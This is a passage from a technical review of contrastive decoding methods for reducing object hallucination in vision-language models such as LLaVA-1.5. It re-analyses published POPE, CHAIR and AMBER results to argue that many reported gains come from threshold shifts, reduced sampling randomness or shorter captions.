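where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that can't tell present from absent objects has a d-prime of zero, however often it says "yes". The threshold is measured from the midpoint between the two peaks. It is positive for a model that leans towards "no" and negative for one that leans towards "yes".

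Yin and colleagues don't report d-prime. The values below are calculations from their published percentages, and they depend on the assumption of equal widths.

| Questions | Decoding | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | Greedy | 0.763 | 0.021 | 2.75 | 0.66 |
| MSCOCO, random | Greedy with VCD | 0.850 | 0.078 | 2.46 | 0.19 |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 0.849 | 0.231 | 1.77 | −0.15 |
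| GQA, adversarial | Greedy with VCD | 0.913 | 0.353 | 1.74 | −0.49 |

VCD moved the threshold towards "yes" on both sets of questions and didn't raise sensitivity on either. On the MSCOCO questions, sensitivity seems to have gone down even though accuracy went up. Accuracy improved because the best threshold on balanced questions is zero, and VCD moved the model closer to it. On the GQA questions, the threshold was already close to zero, and VCD moved it away.

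POPE's answer key for the GQA photographs comes from an automatic segmentation model rather than hand-marked objects, so the GQA figures may reflect more errors in the key than the MSCOCO figures do.

### Two sham methods

If VCD's gain comes from a threshold shift, then a crude method that makes the model say "yes" more often should do about as well. Yin and colleagues tried two such methods. The first adds an instruction to the prompt to answer "yes" if possible. The second outputs "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" differ by less than a set amount. Neither uses a reference pass or any extra information about the image.

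On the random MSCOCO questions, the prompt raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 87.1% to 87.6%, and the close-call rule raised it to 89.6%, a point above VCD. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, both sham methods beat VCD (90.2% and 90.0%, against 89.2%). The sham methods also fail on the questions where VCD fails; on the adversarial GQA questions, for example, the close-call rule lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 80.9% to 76.4%.

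Yin and colleagues conclude that VCD's gains have nothing to do with reducing hallucination. The sham results alone don't establish that, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways. The close-call rule allows a more direct comparison. It answers "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds a fixed level slightly below one half. This changes only the threshold, not how the model ranks the questions, so it shows what hit rate and false-alarm rate LLaVA-1.5-7B could have had without VCD. The false-alarm rates below are again calculated from the published percentages for MSCOCO photographs.

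| Absent objects | Greedy | Close-call rule | VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.1% | 4.6% | 7.8% |
| Popular | 4.6% | 9.2% | 12.6% |
| Adversarial | 9.0% | 16.5% | 21.2% |

Each method has the same hit rate in all three rows, because the questions about present objects are the same. The hit rate is 76% for greedy decoding, 84% for the close-call rule and 85% for VCD. Compared with the close-call rule, VCD correctly said yes to about one more present object in a hundred and wrongly said yes to three to five more absent objects in a hundred. This comparison doesn't rely on bell curves.

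The close-call rule also provides a check on the d-prime values, because it can't change sensitivity. Its calculated d-prime on the random questions is 2.67, not 2.75, so the equal-width assumption is slightly off and may explain about a quarter of VCD's apparent loss. The rest seems to be real for this model. On the other two models that Yin and colleagues tested, the loss mostly disappears. The calculated d-prime on random questions falls from 2.74 to 2.60 for the larger LLaVA-1.5 and from 2.71 to 2.68 for Qwen-VL. A threshold shift alone could produce these changes.

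The labelling errors that Neuhaus and Hein found in POPE also make a shift towards "yes" look better than it is.

### When most of the objects are absent

Most uses won't have POPE's even balance of present and absent objects. For example, if a program checked every photograph against a list of 80 objects, most of its questions would be about objects that aren't there.

Suppose only 10% of the named objects are present, and LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps the hit and false-alarm rates it had on the random MSCOCO questions. Out of 1,000 questions, 100 would be about present objects and 900 about absent ones.

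| | Greedy | Greedy with VCD |
|---|---|---|
| Present objects found | 76 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Absent objects wrongly affirmed | 19 of 900 | 70 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 95.7% | 91.5% |

With VCD, the model correctly reports nine more objects but also reports 51 more that aren't there. Its "yes" answers are right about 55% of the time, down from about 80% without VCD. Only the mix of questions differs from the test where VCD raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

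At these rates, VCD improves accuracy only if more than about 40% of the named objects are present. If 90% were present, it would raise accuracy from 78% to 86%. A POPE score is therefore little help in predicting accuracy in a particular use unless one knows roughly how often the right answer there is "yes".

### Looking inside the model

The figures so far describe answers, but Bendre and colleagues measured how far each method moved LLaVA-1.5-7B between "no" and "yes" on each of 9,000 POPE questions about MSCOCO photographs. They used greedy decoding and a contrast strength of 1. They measured the shift in log-odds, the difference between the logits for the two answers. A shift of +3.3 multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 27.

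They then took the questions to which the unaided model had answered "yes". The object was present in about 3,450 of these cases and absent in about 260. The 260 are hallucinations, which a useful correction should push towards "no". They ranked all the "yes" answers by how strongly the method pushed them towards "no", with the strongest push at the top. Their selectivity score is the chance that a random hallucinated "yes" ranks above a random correct one. A perfect correction would score 1, and one unrelated to hallucination would score 0.5.

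| | VCD | Instruction contrast | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| Average shift, hallucinated "yes" | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
| Average shift, correct "yes" | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
| Hallucinated "yes" pushed further towards "yes" | 96.5% | 25.7% | 79.7% |

VCD's selectivity is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55). It pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes". With greedy decoding, an answer can change to "no" only if it is pushed towards "no", so VCD could have corrected at most nine of the 257 hallucinations in its run. The published accuracy and share of "yes" answers imply that with VCD the model affirmed about 590 absent objects, up from 257, and missed about 750 present ones, down from about 1,050. Overall accuracy fell from 85.5% to 85.0%.

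Instruction contrast instead pushed answers slightly towards "no". This could change few answers, because the typical "yes" was 3.16 log-odds away from becoming a "no". So these methods don't all lean towards "yes", and Yin and colleagues' account of VCD and SID doesn't extend to every contrastive method.

A selectivity near 0.5 might only mean that the test isn't sensitive enough to detect a selective correction. To check this, Bendre and colleagues built an oracle control, an artificial correction designed to be selective. It lowered "yes" in proportion to the probability that the object was absent, as estimated by their classifier of the model's internal states. The oracle control scored about 0.89 on the same test, so the test can detect a selective correction.

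They then mixed small amounts of the artificial correction into each method's own shifts to find the smallest amount the test could detect. For VCD, this was 0.15 log-odds, about 1/24 of the average size of VCD's own shift. For SID it was 1/18 of the method's average shift, and for instruction contrast it was 1/9. If even a modest part of VCD's correction had tracked hallucination, the test should have detected it.

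The other control tests whether the correction needs to vary between questions. It replaces the contrastive correction with one constant, added to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. The constant contains no information about any image, so it can only shift the threshold for answering "yes". The best constant, +0.84, gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.89% for SID, the best of the three contrastive methods.

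This comparison is somewhat unfair to the contrastive methods, because Bendre and colleagues chose the constant on the same 9,000 questions used to score it, while the contrastive methods ran at their usual strength. A single constant can't overfit 9,000 questions by much, but this one was tuned to a mix of questions on which the model leans towards "no". It would probably lower the score on questions like the adversarial ones from GQA.

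They also ran a fairer version, which doesn't choose the constant for accuracy. It replaces each method's corrections with that method's own average:

| Method | Accuracy as designed | Accuracy with its average shift |
|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.04% | 86.48% |
| Instruction contrast | 85.04% | 84.93% |
| SID | 85.89% | 86.43% |

Only the variation between questions could carry information about the picture. Removing it made VCD and SID more accurate, while instruction contrast lost 0.11 points, or ten questions out of 9,000. This is probably the most damaging result for VCD and SID as yes/no methods, because a developer could get a larger gain on POPE by adding a fixed number, without a second pass.

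### Replies to the critics

**VCD's gains don't depend on sampling.** The supplement to the VCD paper reports that VCD also raises LLaVA-1.5's score with greedy decoding, from 87.1% to 88.5% on the random MSCOCO questions, which agrees almost exactly with Yin and colleagues' result. But the supplement's precision and recall figures imply the same trade-off as before. The hit rate rises from 76% to 85%, the false-alarm rate rises from 2.1% to 7.6%, and the calculated d-prime falls from 2.75 to 2.45. The greedy results therefore support the critics' reading.

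**Two of the three selectivity scores are above chance.** Bendre and colleagues dismiss SID's 0.691 because SID pushes both groups towards "yes". That isn't a good reason, since the direction of the average push affects only the threshold. Sensitivity depends on the gap between the two groups' pushes, and SID raised correct answers by 1.5 log-odds more than hallucinated ones. In principle, a developer could keep that gap and move the threshold back.

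But SID could produce this gap simply by strengthening whichever answer the model already leaned towards, which seems to be most of what it does. Its average shift over all 9,000 questions was only +0.63, which implies that it pushed the model's "no" answers further towards "no", by about 1.0 on average. Confident answers are more often right, so if SID shifts them more, it will favour correct answers without adding any information. The test with constants also supports this explanation. SID's d-prime, calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers, is about 2.2, compared with 2.3 for both greedy decoding and instruction contrast.

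Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that their internal analysis covers only one model. All of the evidence above comes from open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, most of it from LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023. It doesn't rule out that a contrast can improve sensitivity.

The best evidence that a better score can reflect better seeing comes from a method called AvisC. Its reference pass keeps only the parts of the image that attract unusually high attention and blanks out the rest, roughly the reverse of SID. On POPE, Chen and colleagues found that AvisC raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's hit rate from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered its false-alarm rate from 8.1% to 7.0%. A threshold shift alone can't do this, because it moves both rates in the same direction. However, the run used sampling, so some of the change may reflect less randomness. In the same run, SID had higher accuracy than AvisC (84.7%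 compared with 84.5%) but its false-alarm rate rose, so ranking the two by accuracy would favor the method that made more false claims.

AvisC also did best in Chen and colleagues' test with five options. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 71.1% to 83.1%, and moved the scores in the right direction on 98.3% of the questions. This format has no "yes" option for a model to favor. A model might still prefer certain letters, such as A, but the test put every object in each of the five positions and averaged the corrections, so a preference for a letter would cancel out. This makes it fairly likely that AvisC uses information from the image.

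**Correcting a badly placed threshold seems useful**, and critics tend to overlook this. On the MSCOCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B missed almost a quarter of the objects that were present and said "yes" to few that were absent. Saying "yes" more readily would help a user who mainly wants to avoid misses, such as someone searching an archive for every photograph with a bicycle. But to choose the threshold well, a developer needs to know the base rate (how often the right answer is "yes") and how serious each kind of error is relative to the other, and can then set the threshold directly. VCD shifts it by an amount that depends on how the model reacts to noise, without accounting for the base rate or the seriousness of the errors.

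### Later methods and other kinds of question

Despite these problems, POPE remains the main evidence for some newer methods. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (Tong, Xia and Zhou, 2025) takes its reference from an early layer of the vision encoder, which captures edges and colours but little about what the objects are. The body of the paper reports results only on POPE, comparing the method with ordinary sampling and VCD.

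On the random MSCOCO questions, their method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 83.2% to 85.8%. Hits went up and false alarms went down, so the method doesn't merely push the model towards "yes". But the comparison leaves out greedy decoding, which scored 87.1% for this model in Yin and colleagues' experiment. VCD also lowered the model's recall in these runs, from 72.6% to 67.9%, whereas it raised recall by about ten points in the original paper. Whether VCD shifts answers towards "yes" or "no" seems to depend on implementation details.

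Another model, Molmo, improves much more, from 45.7% to 60.8%. However, it starts below the 50% expected from a coin flip, with a recall of only 19%. A baseline that poor suggests a problem with the set-up, perhaps with the form of the answers, and an intervention that happened to fix this problem would look like a large improvement in perception. Tong and colleagues attribute the low recall of all their models to training data that leads the models to answer "no".

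A test with several kinds of question can show whether an improvement extends beyond yes/no answers. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RSHallu*, built one for aerial and satellite images, with 2,023 questions about five topics. Their decoding method doesn't subtract a reference pass. It picks late layers of the language model that pay relatively more attention to the image than the last layer does, and mixes their scores into the final ones. The table gives the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers without hallucinations under greedy decoding, as judged by a larger model:

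| Topic of the question | Ordinary decoding | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an object exists | 64.5% | 68.2% |
| Attributes of an object | 35.7% | 35.8% |
| Relations between objects | 36.8% | 40.6% |
| The scene as a whole | 60.6% | 53.8% |
| Attributes of the image, such as its resolution | 31.3% | 20.1% |
| All questions | 49.7% | 50.4% |

Despite a respectable gain on existence questions, the method gained less than a point overall because the model got worse at describing the scene and recognising the type of image. GeoChat, a model trained on such images, also gained most on existence questions (from 50.3% to 55.8%), while VHM, another specialised model, made small gains on all five topics.

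Zhou and colleagues suggest that the method does well on existence questions because it calibrates probabilities well when there are only two possible answers, which is close to saying that it adjusts the threshold. Their score doesn't separate hits from false alarms, so it can't show whether the model also became better at recognising what is in the image. They had added questions with negative answers and questions about things that aren't there, and a model that answers "no" more readily would also score higher on this mix.

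## How much of the gain comes from removing randomness?

Many papers compare a contrastive method with plain sampling, but the method's plausibility constraint also removes much of sampling's randomness. Some of the reported gain may come from choosing fewer unlikely tokens, which greedy decoding also does, without a second pass through the model. In studies of image descriptions that separated the effect of contrast from that of reduced randomness, greedy decoding alone mostly matched or beat VCD, SID and instruction contrast. A few newer methods seem to beat greedy decoding.

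### How the constraint raises accuracy by itself

Yin and colleagues give an example in which LLaVA-1.5-7B is asked whether a picture contains a cell phone. The model assigns a probability of 91.2% to "no", the correct answer, and 8.8% to "yes". Greedy decoding is therefore always right, while sampling is wrong about 9% of the time. With the usual threshold of 0.1, the constraint removes any answer with less than a tenth of the top probability, which here is 9.12%. This removes "yes", so sampling can only answer "no", even without the reference pass.

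The constraint removes less of the randomness when the model is less sure. It would keep an answer with a probability of 20%, and sampling would still give that answer in one run out of five. When the model is confident but wrong, the constraint also removes the chance of sampling the right answer. If "yes" were the right answer to the phone question, the model would sometimes have given it without the constraint. The constraint raises accuracy on average only because the model's top answer is usually right.

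Subtraction can remove randomness too, as it did with the black banana, where it made the model's preferred answer even more likely.

Removing randomness can raise accuracy by about as much as the gains that papers report for their methods. On the MSCOCO questions in POPE, switching from sampling to greedy decoding raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by about 3.4 points in Yin and colleagues' runs, and Qwen-VL's by 0.8 to 1.7 points. *BTS* (Shin, 2026) compares greedy decoding with the scores in the original VCD paper, which used sampling. In that paper, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7% on the random variant and from 79.0% to 80.9% on the adversarial one. Shin's greedy runs, with no intervention, scored 88.2% on the random variant and 83.6% on the adversarial one. The code and the exact sets of questions differ, so this comparison is only approximate.

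### The constraint without the contrast

To isolate the constraint, Yin and colleagues added it to plain sampling and left out the reference pass. They used POPE's GQA photographs, where the models' answers are closer to an even balance of "yes" and "no" and a threshold shift therefore helps less. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B; every column except the last uses sampling:

| Absent objects | Sampling | Constraint alone | VCD | SID | Greedy |
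|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.8% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| Popular | 77.3% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Adversarial | 75.1% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 76.3% | 80.9% |

The constraint alone produced nearly all of VCD's gain on the popular and adversarial questions, but only a little over half on the random ones. Across the three models tested, its share of the gain ranged from about half to more than nine tenths. Yin and colleagues' claim that it accounts for nearly all of the gain is therefore too strong.

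They also say the constraint reduces sampling to greedy search, which is true in the phone example but not in general. In the table, the constraint closed only 20% to 30% of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding. On many of these questions, the model evidently gives substantial probability to both answers, so the constraint leaves both available.

(Some of the figures need care. The paper's text puts the constraint's gain at about 2.5%, but the GQA results show 1.2 to 1.6 points. On the six question sets from the other two photo collections, LLaVA-1.5-7B's results for instruction contrast and for the constraint alone are identical to the last digit. Either the contrast changed almost nothing or one set of figures is a copy of the other.)

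The same experiment gives less favorable results for VCD on other tests. MME consists of yes/no questions about images, with separate scores for perception and for cognition, such as simple arithmetic. LLaVA-Bench consists of open-ended questions, and a language model grades the answers.

| Test | Sampling | Sampling, constraint alone | Sampling with VCD | Greedy | Greedy with VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
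| MME perception | 1282.1 | 1392.4 | 1361.7 | 1475.1 | 1389.9 |
| MME cognition | 286.7 | 302.6 | 278.6 | 349.6 | 294.6 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 64.3 | 65.3 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 64.6 |
| CHAIR, per caption (lower is better) | 23.2 | 22.4 | 25.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| CHAIR, per object (lower is better) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.2 | 8.1 |

VCD raised the perception score by 80 points over sampling alone, but the constraint by itself raised it by 110, so the contrast lowered the score. Comparing only sampling with and without VCD would hide this loss. The contrast also worsened results on the other four measures, and on all five when the starting point was greedy decoding. SID showed the same pattern, with a perception score of 1396.4 under greedy decoding and false objects in 24.9% of captions.

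### Captions from newer models

Bendre and colleagues repeated the captioning test with LLaVA-1.5-7B and two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. Each model described 500 MSCOCO photographs in detail, in up to 1,024 tokens each. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention at least one object not in the photograph.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
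| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling, constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding has the lowest score on every model, and also the lowest per-object score. On Qwen2.5-VL, the constraint alone cut the share of captions with a false object by 7.7 points. Adding VCD's contrast reduced that cut to 2.4 points.

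The constraint matters more in a long caption than in a one-word answer because each token is another chance to make an error. Suppose the tokens that fail the constraint together have 3% of the probability at each step. Plain sampling would then pick at least one of them in 95% of 100-token captions. One such token can introduce an object that isn't in the image, and the rest of the caption may then elaborate on it.

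Constrained sampling can avoid those tokens and still produce text quite different from greedy decoding's. On LLaVA-Bench, Bendre and colleagues measured overlap as the number of distinct tokens two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. For LLaVA-1.5, the overlap with the greedy answer was 0.41 under the constraint and 0.34 under plain sampling. The constraint raised the grade only from 56.1 to 56.7, compared with 62.1 for greedy decoding. On Qwen2.5-VL, it recovered most of the difference between sampling and greedy decoding, raising the grade from 73.9 to 80.6, compared with 83.6 for greedy.

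Other groups have also found that VCD doesn't improve greedy captions:

- Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *ASCD*, reran VCD with greedy decoding on three models. The share of captions with a false object rose from 53.2% to 56.8% on LLaVA-1.5, from 31.6% to 37.2% on LLaVA-NeXT and from 29.0% to 39.4% on Phi2-SigLIP. Instruction contrast did slightly better than greedy decoding on LLaVA-1.5 (52.8%) and worse on the other two.
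- Shin tested a noised-image contrast similar to VCD on 500 photographs. It removed every false object from 54 captions that had contained one, but introduced false objects into 60 that had contained none.
- *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) combined VCD with greedy decoding and found that the per-object score rose from 14.4 to 15.0. On a version of the model trained to hallucinate less, it rose from 3.4 to 5.1, so VCD undid part of what the training had achieved.

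### Random noise in place of the contrast

If the contrast carries information about which objects are real, replacing it with random numbers should make the captions worse. Bendre and colleagues recorded VCD's correction for about 1.7 million candidate tokens. They then kept the constraint and generated new captions using random corrections with the same mean and spread. On LLaVA-1.5, 51.4% of the captions generated with random corrections contained a false object, compared with 57.2% for real VCD. The same replacement for SID gave 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for real SID. Each figure is an average of three runs.

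Random numbers contain no information about what is in a photograph, so there is no reason to expect them to do better than the constraint alone, which scored 53.4%. The two-point difference is probably due to chance, or perhaps to a difference in set-up. Shin's counts suggest a similar margin of error. If 114 captions change and each change is equally likely to be good or bad, the score will typically move by about two points. VCD did nearly six points worse than the random numbers, which is harder to explain by chance. In this setting, its contrast seems to have cancelled the benefit of the constraint.

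### Which objects the contrast promotes

Bendre and colleagues also checked whether the contrast had amplified each object word in the captions (raised its logit) or suppressed it. The table shows the percentage amplified, first for real objects and then for false ones.

| Model | VCD (real / false) | Instruction contrast (real / false) | SID (real / false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 61.1 / 66.5 | 59.9 / 69.0 | 60.8 / 51.1 |
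| Qwen2.5-VL | 37.5 / 51.1 | 55.1 / 53.9 | 70.5 / 61.3 |
| InternVL3 | 54.7 / 68.3 | 51.8 / 61.5 | 90.6 / 87.6 |

Among the false objects that appeared in captions, all three methods had amplified more than they had suppressed, on every model. This count has a selection bias, because amplifying a word makes it more likely to appear in the caption, and a false object that the contrast successfully suppressed never appears there. Even a good method could therefore have amplified most of the false objects that remain.

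A second count avoids most of this problem by including every object word among the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, whether or not the model wrote it. On LLaVA-1.5, VCD still amplified real and false objects at similar rates, 53.3% and 49.7%. On the other two models, it amplified false objects slightly more often than real ones.

SID did better. On LLaVA-1.5 it amplified 58.7% of real objects and only 38.8% of false ones. The figures were 58.2% and 51.9% on Qwen2.5-VL, and 66.0% and 56.2% on InternVL3. SID's average correction also favoured real objects over false ones on all three models. So, as with the yes/no questions, the fact that SID amplified most objects of both kinds on the two newer models isn't a good reason to discount those results, as Bendre and colleagues do.

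SID may just be strengthening candidates the model already preferred, as it seems to do on yes/no questions. Either way, this selectivity didn't improve captions on the newer models, where SID produced more captions with false objects than the constraint alone did.

### What these results leave open

The captioning experiments show that the contrast adds little or does harm at the settings tried. They don't show that every contrast is useless.

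SID on LLaVA-1.5 is the main exception to the pattern. Its 51.8% is well below plain sampling and 1.6 points below the constraint alone, and its per-object score is also lower than the constraint's (15.0 compared with 16.3). The 1.6-point difference is small enough to be chance, but the token counts for this model make a real effect plausible. SID hasn't shown a clear advantage over greedy decoding, however. Greedy decoding was ahead in the experiments by Bendre and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues, while *CHASD* (2026) reports a near tie, with 49.0% for SID and 49.6% for greedy decoding.

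Bendre and colleagues ran their main comparison at a contrast strength of 1 and a threshold of 0.1, the usual defaults. Raising the threshold to 0.2 improved VCD's and SID's captions slightly on all three models, but greedy decoding still did better. They didn't report caption results for other contrast strengths. A stronger contrast improved instruction contrast's results in Chen and colleagues' five-option test, so results at the default settings may understate how well some methods can work.

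CHAIR is also a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues report how many real objects their captions mention, so greedy decoding's lead could come partly from leaving out correct detail.

The two papers also report very different CHAIR levels, probably mostly because of caption length. In one, 21.6% of greedy captions contain a false object, compared with 50.0% of LLaVA-1.5's in the other. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, sampled captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B under two length limits and found false objects in 25.2% of captions at 64 tokens and 53.0% at 128. Yin and colleagues don't state their limit, but their figures fit a short one. We can therefore compare how the two papers rank the methods, but not their CHAIR levels, and greedy decoding beats VCD in both.

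### Newer methods that report gains

The largest reported gain over greedy decoding comes from ASCD, Wang and colleagues' method. It cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a false object from 53.2% to 35.6%. The share also fell for the 13-billion-parameter version (51.2% to 33.0%) and Qwen2.5-VL (31.2% to 24.4%). Less randomness can't explain these results, because decoding was greedy both with and without ASCD.

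But ASCD both subtracts a reference pass and changes the normal pass, adjusting attention heads that focus on text so that the image has more influence. The comparison with greedy decoding doesn't show how much each step contributes to the gain. The main results also omit caption length and the share of real objects mentioned.

*CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) subtracts two reference passes. One keeps only the least attended parts of the image, as SID does. The other drops the image, along with the most attended words in the prompt and in the caption so far. The strength of this second contrast grows as the caption gets longer, because the image has less influence on later tokens. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CRoPS cut the share of captions with a false object from 57.0% to 39.5%, and the share of real objects mentioned rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.3%.

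The baseline for CRoPS was nucleus sampling, which here draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The main results don't include greedy decoding, but they do include VCD at 53.3% and SID at 48.9%. A separate comparison gives 50.7% for beam search, which tracks several candidate captions and involves no random draws. Greedy decoding scores about 50% to 53% for this model in other groups' runs with long captions. Removing randomness therefore seems unlikely to account for the whole gain, but a direct comparison would settle the question.

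Shin found a smaller gain over greedy decoding on yes/no questions, using a reference pass without the image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on the adversarial variant of POPE rose from 83.6% to 84.5%. The model wrongly said "yes" to 125 absent objects instead of 141, and wrongly said "no" to 247 present ones instead of 253. Both kinds of error fell, so the model wasn't just saying "yes" more or less readily. Out of 2,400 answers, 38 were corrected and 16 spoiled, a small but statistically significant improvement. On LLaVA-NeXT, however, every changed answer went from "no" to "yes".

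On captions, the same contrast raised the share with a false object from 51.4% to 54.8%, which could be chance, and significantly worsened the per-object score. AvisC, which did well on yes/no questions, also does badly on captions. *CHASD* reports that 59.4% of its captions on LLaVA-1.5 had a false object, compared with 49.6% for greedy decoding. The new method in that paper lowered the share to 47.0%, but its per-object score was slightly worse than that of greedy decoding (14.2 compared with 14.0).

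Uneven baselines are still common. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) runs its own method with greedy decoding but VCD with nucleus sampling, following the original papers. This uses each method as its designers intended, but puts VCD at a disadvantage.

Li and colleagues compare their method, VEGD, with plain sampling at temperature 1. VEGD includes a plausibility constraint with a threshold of 0.4, so the less likely of two answers needs a probability of almost 29% to remain eligible. VEGD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on POPE's MSCOCO questions from 80.6% to 85.9%. Greedy decoding alone averages between 85.5% and 86.0% in runs by Yin and colleagues, Bendre and colleagues, and Shin.

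## Do lower hallucination scores cost information or other abilities?

Answers with lower hallucination scores often contain less information. Because CHAIR doesn't count omitted objects, a model can improve its score by mentioning less. In a September 2026 comparison of six methods, nearly every reduction in false objects came with a loss of real ones. It is harder to tell whether the methods weaken other abilities, such as seeing fine detail or doing mathematics, because most tests were too small or too narrow.

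### How omission improves a score

Suppose annotators marked five objects in a photograph: a person, a bicycle, a dog, a bench and a car. Three captions of it might score as follows:

| Objects mentioned | Correct | False | Omitted | CHAIR, per object | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, bicycle, dog, bench, handbag | 4 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Person, bicycle | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0% | 40% |
| Person, bicycle, dog, bench | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

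CHAIR gives the last two captions the same perfect score, although one gives half as much information. Object recall, the share of annotated objects that the captions mention, distinguishes between them. AMBER, a test with 1,004 images and detailed hand-made lists of their contents, has an equivalent measure called Cover.

Omission affects CHAIR's two figures differently. The per-caption figure tends to fall when captions mention fewer things, because every mention is a chance to err. The per-object figure falls only if the dropped mentions were false more often than the rest. Anand and colleagues report an extreme case on Qwen2-VL with ClearSight, a method that adjusts attention weights. The share of captions with a false object fell from 33.2% to 13.5%, but recall also fell, from 68.1% to 38.2%. The share of mentioned objects that were false rose slightly, from 8.0% to 8.7%.

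Usually the dropped mentions are worse than average, because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* measures how much a model can gain by simply stopping sooner. The experiment added a constant to the logit of the token that ends the text, which gives LLaVA-1.5-7B no information about the image:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B, greedy decoding | Words per caption | Captions with a false object | False share of objects mentioned | Recall |
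|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 90 | 47.2% | 14.4% | 80.5% |
| Stopping somewhat earlier | 67 | 34.6% | 10.6% | 76.4% |
| Stopping much earlier | 48 | 18.6% | 6.3% | 65.0% |

A method that reported only the CHAIR figures in the last row would seem to have removed more than half of the model's hallucinations.

Caption length is a poor measure of recall, though. RLAIF-V, a version of the same model trained to hallucinate less, wrote slightly longer captions than the original (93 words) but named only 2.2 kinds of object per caption on average, down from 3.2.

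Training can lower a model's hallucination rate by making it leave objects out of its captions, much as a model can avoid false answers by declining to answer. In *Beyond Saying Less*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a penalty on the hallucination rate of its whole response. The share of mentioned objects that were false fell to 4%, but the share of real objects that the model mentioned also fell sharply.

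### Six methods on three models

*Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri et al., 2026) pairs each hallucination score with a measure of content. It tests six methods on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, with greedy decoding as the baseline. VCD and M3ID subtract a reference pass's scores, while AGLA adds the scores from a second pass run on a masked copy of the image. CAAC adjusts attention weights, and CEI and AFTER edit the language model's internal states.

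These are the results for LLaVA-NeXT on 500 MSCOCO photographs and on AMBER:

| Method | Captions with a false object | Recall | AMBER hallucination rate | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 33.0% | 64.7% | 50.3% | 61.1% |
| VCD | 42.6% | 69.9% | 59.2% | 63.6% |
| M3ID | 40.8% | 65.2% | 61.3% | 60.4% |
| AGLA | 29.6% | 59.4% | 50.3% | 59.9% |
| AFTER | 25.8% | 62.9% | 35.6% | 58.7% |
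| CAAC | 30.0% | 64.8% | 48.2% | 60.5% |
| CEI | 30.6% | 64.5% | 51.1% | 60.7% |

On the MSCOCO photographs, VCD and M3ID raised both hallucination and recall, and AGLA and AFTER lowered both. CAAC and CEI reduced hallucination and kept recall almost unchanged, but their reductions were only 15 and 12 captions out of 500, which could be due to chance.

Two of the study's four authors, Fazli and Zhu, also designed CAAC and CEI, but the study includes unfavorable results for both methods. On LLaVA-1.5, CAAC and CEI lost 5 and 11 points of recall, and Fazli and colleagues attribute the methods' low hallucination rates on that model entirely to a more cautious style.

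The main result is that hallucination and content rise together across the methods on LLaVA-NeXT, with r = 0.73 for CHAIR and recall and r = 0.70 for AMBER's hallucination rate and Cover (an r of 1 would put all the points on a rising straight line). But each correlation is based on seven points, the baseline and six methods. The standard formula gives 95% intervals of about −0.05 to 0.96 and −0.11 to 0.95, so a correlation of zero can't be ruled out in either case.

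The other two models strengthen the case somewhat. The correlations calculated from the published tables are 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP on CHAIR, and 0.77 and 0.20 on AMBER. All six correlations across the three models are positive, but they aren't independent because they share methods and images.

A simple count is more convincing than any of these correlations. In ten of the 18 combinations of method and model, the method reduced the share of captions with a false object, and recall fell in nine of those ten. The exception is CAAC on LLaVA-NeXT, where recall rose by 0.1 points. On AMBER, the hallucination rate fell in nine combinations, and Cover fell in eight of those nine. These losses were small, at most 2.5 points. For example, CAAC cut LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate from 31.3% to 23.0%, while Cover fell by only 0.4 points.

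AFTER was the exception on AMBER. On LLaVA-1.5 it lowered the hallucination rate by one point and raised Cover from 48.7% to 51.4%. But its designers used AMBER to choose which attention heads to edit and to train a small helper network, so this test probably overstates its benefits.

More hallucination didn't always come with more information. On InstructBLIP, VCD and M3ID produced more captions with false objects than greedy decoding did, and their recall was lower.

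### Is the exchange a good one?

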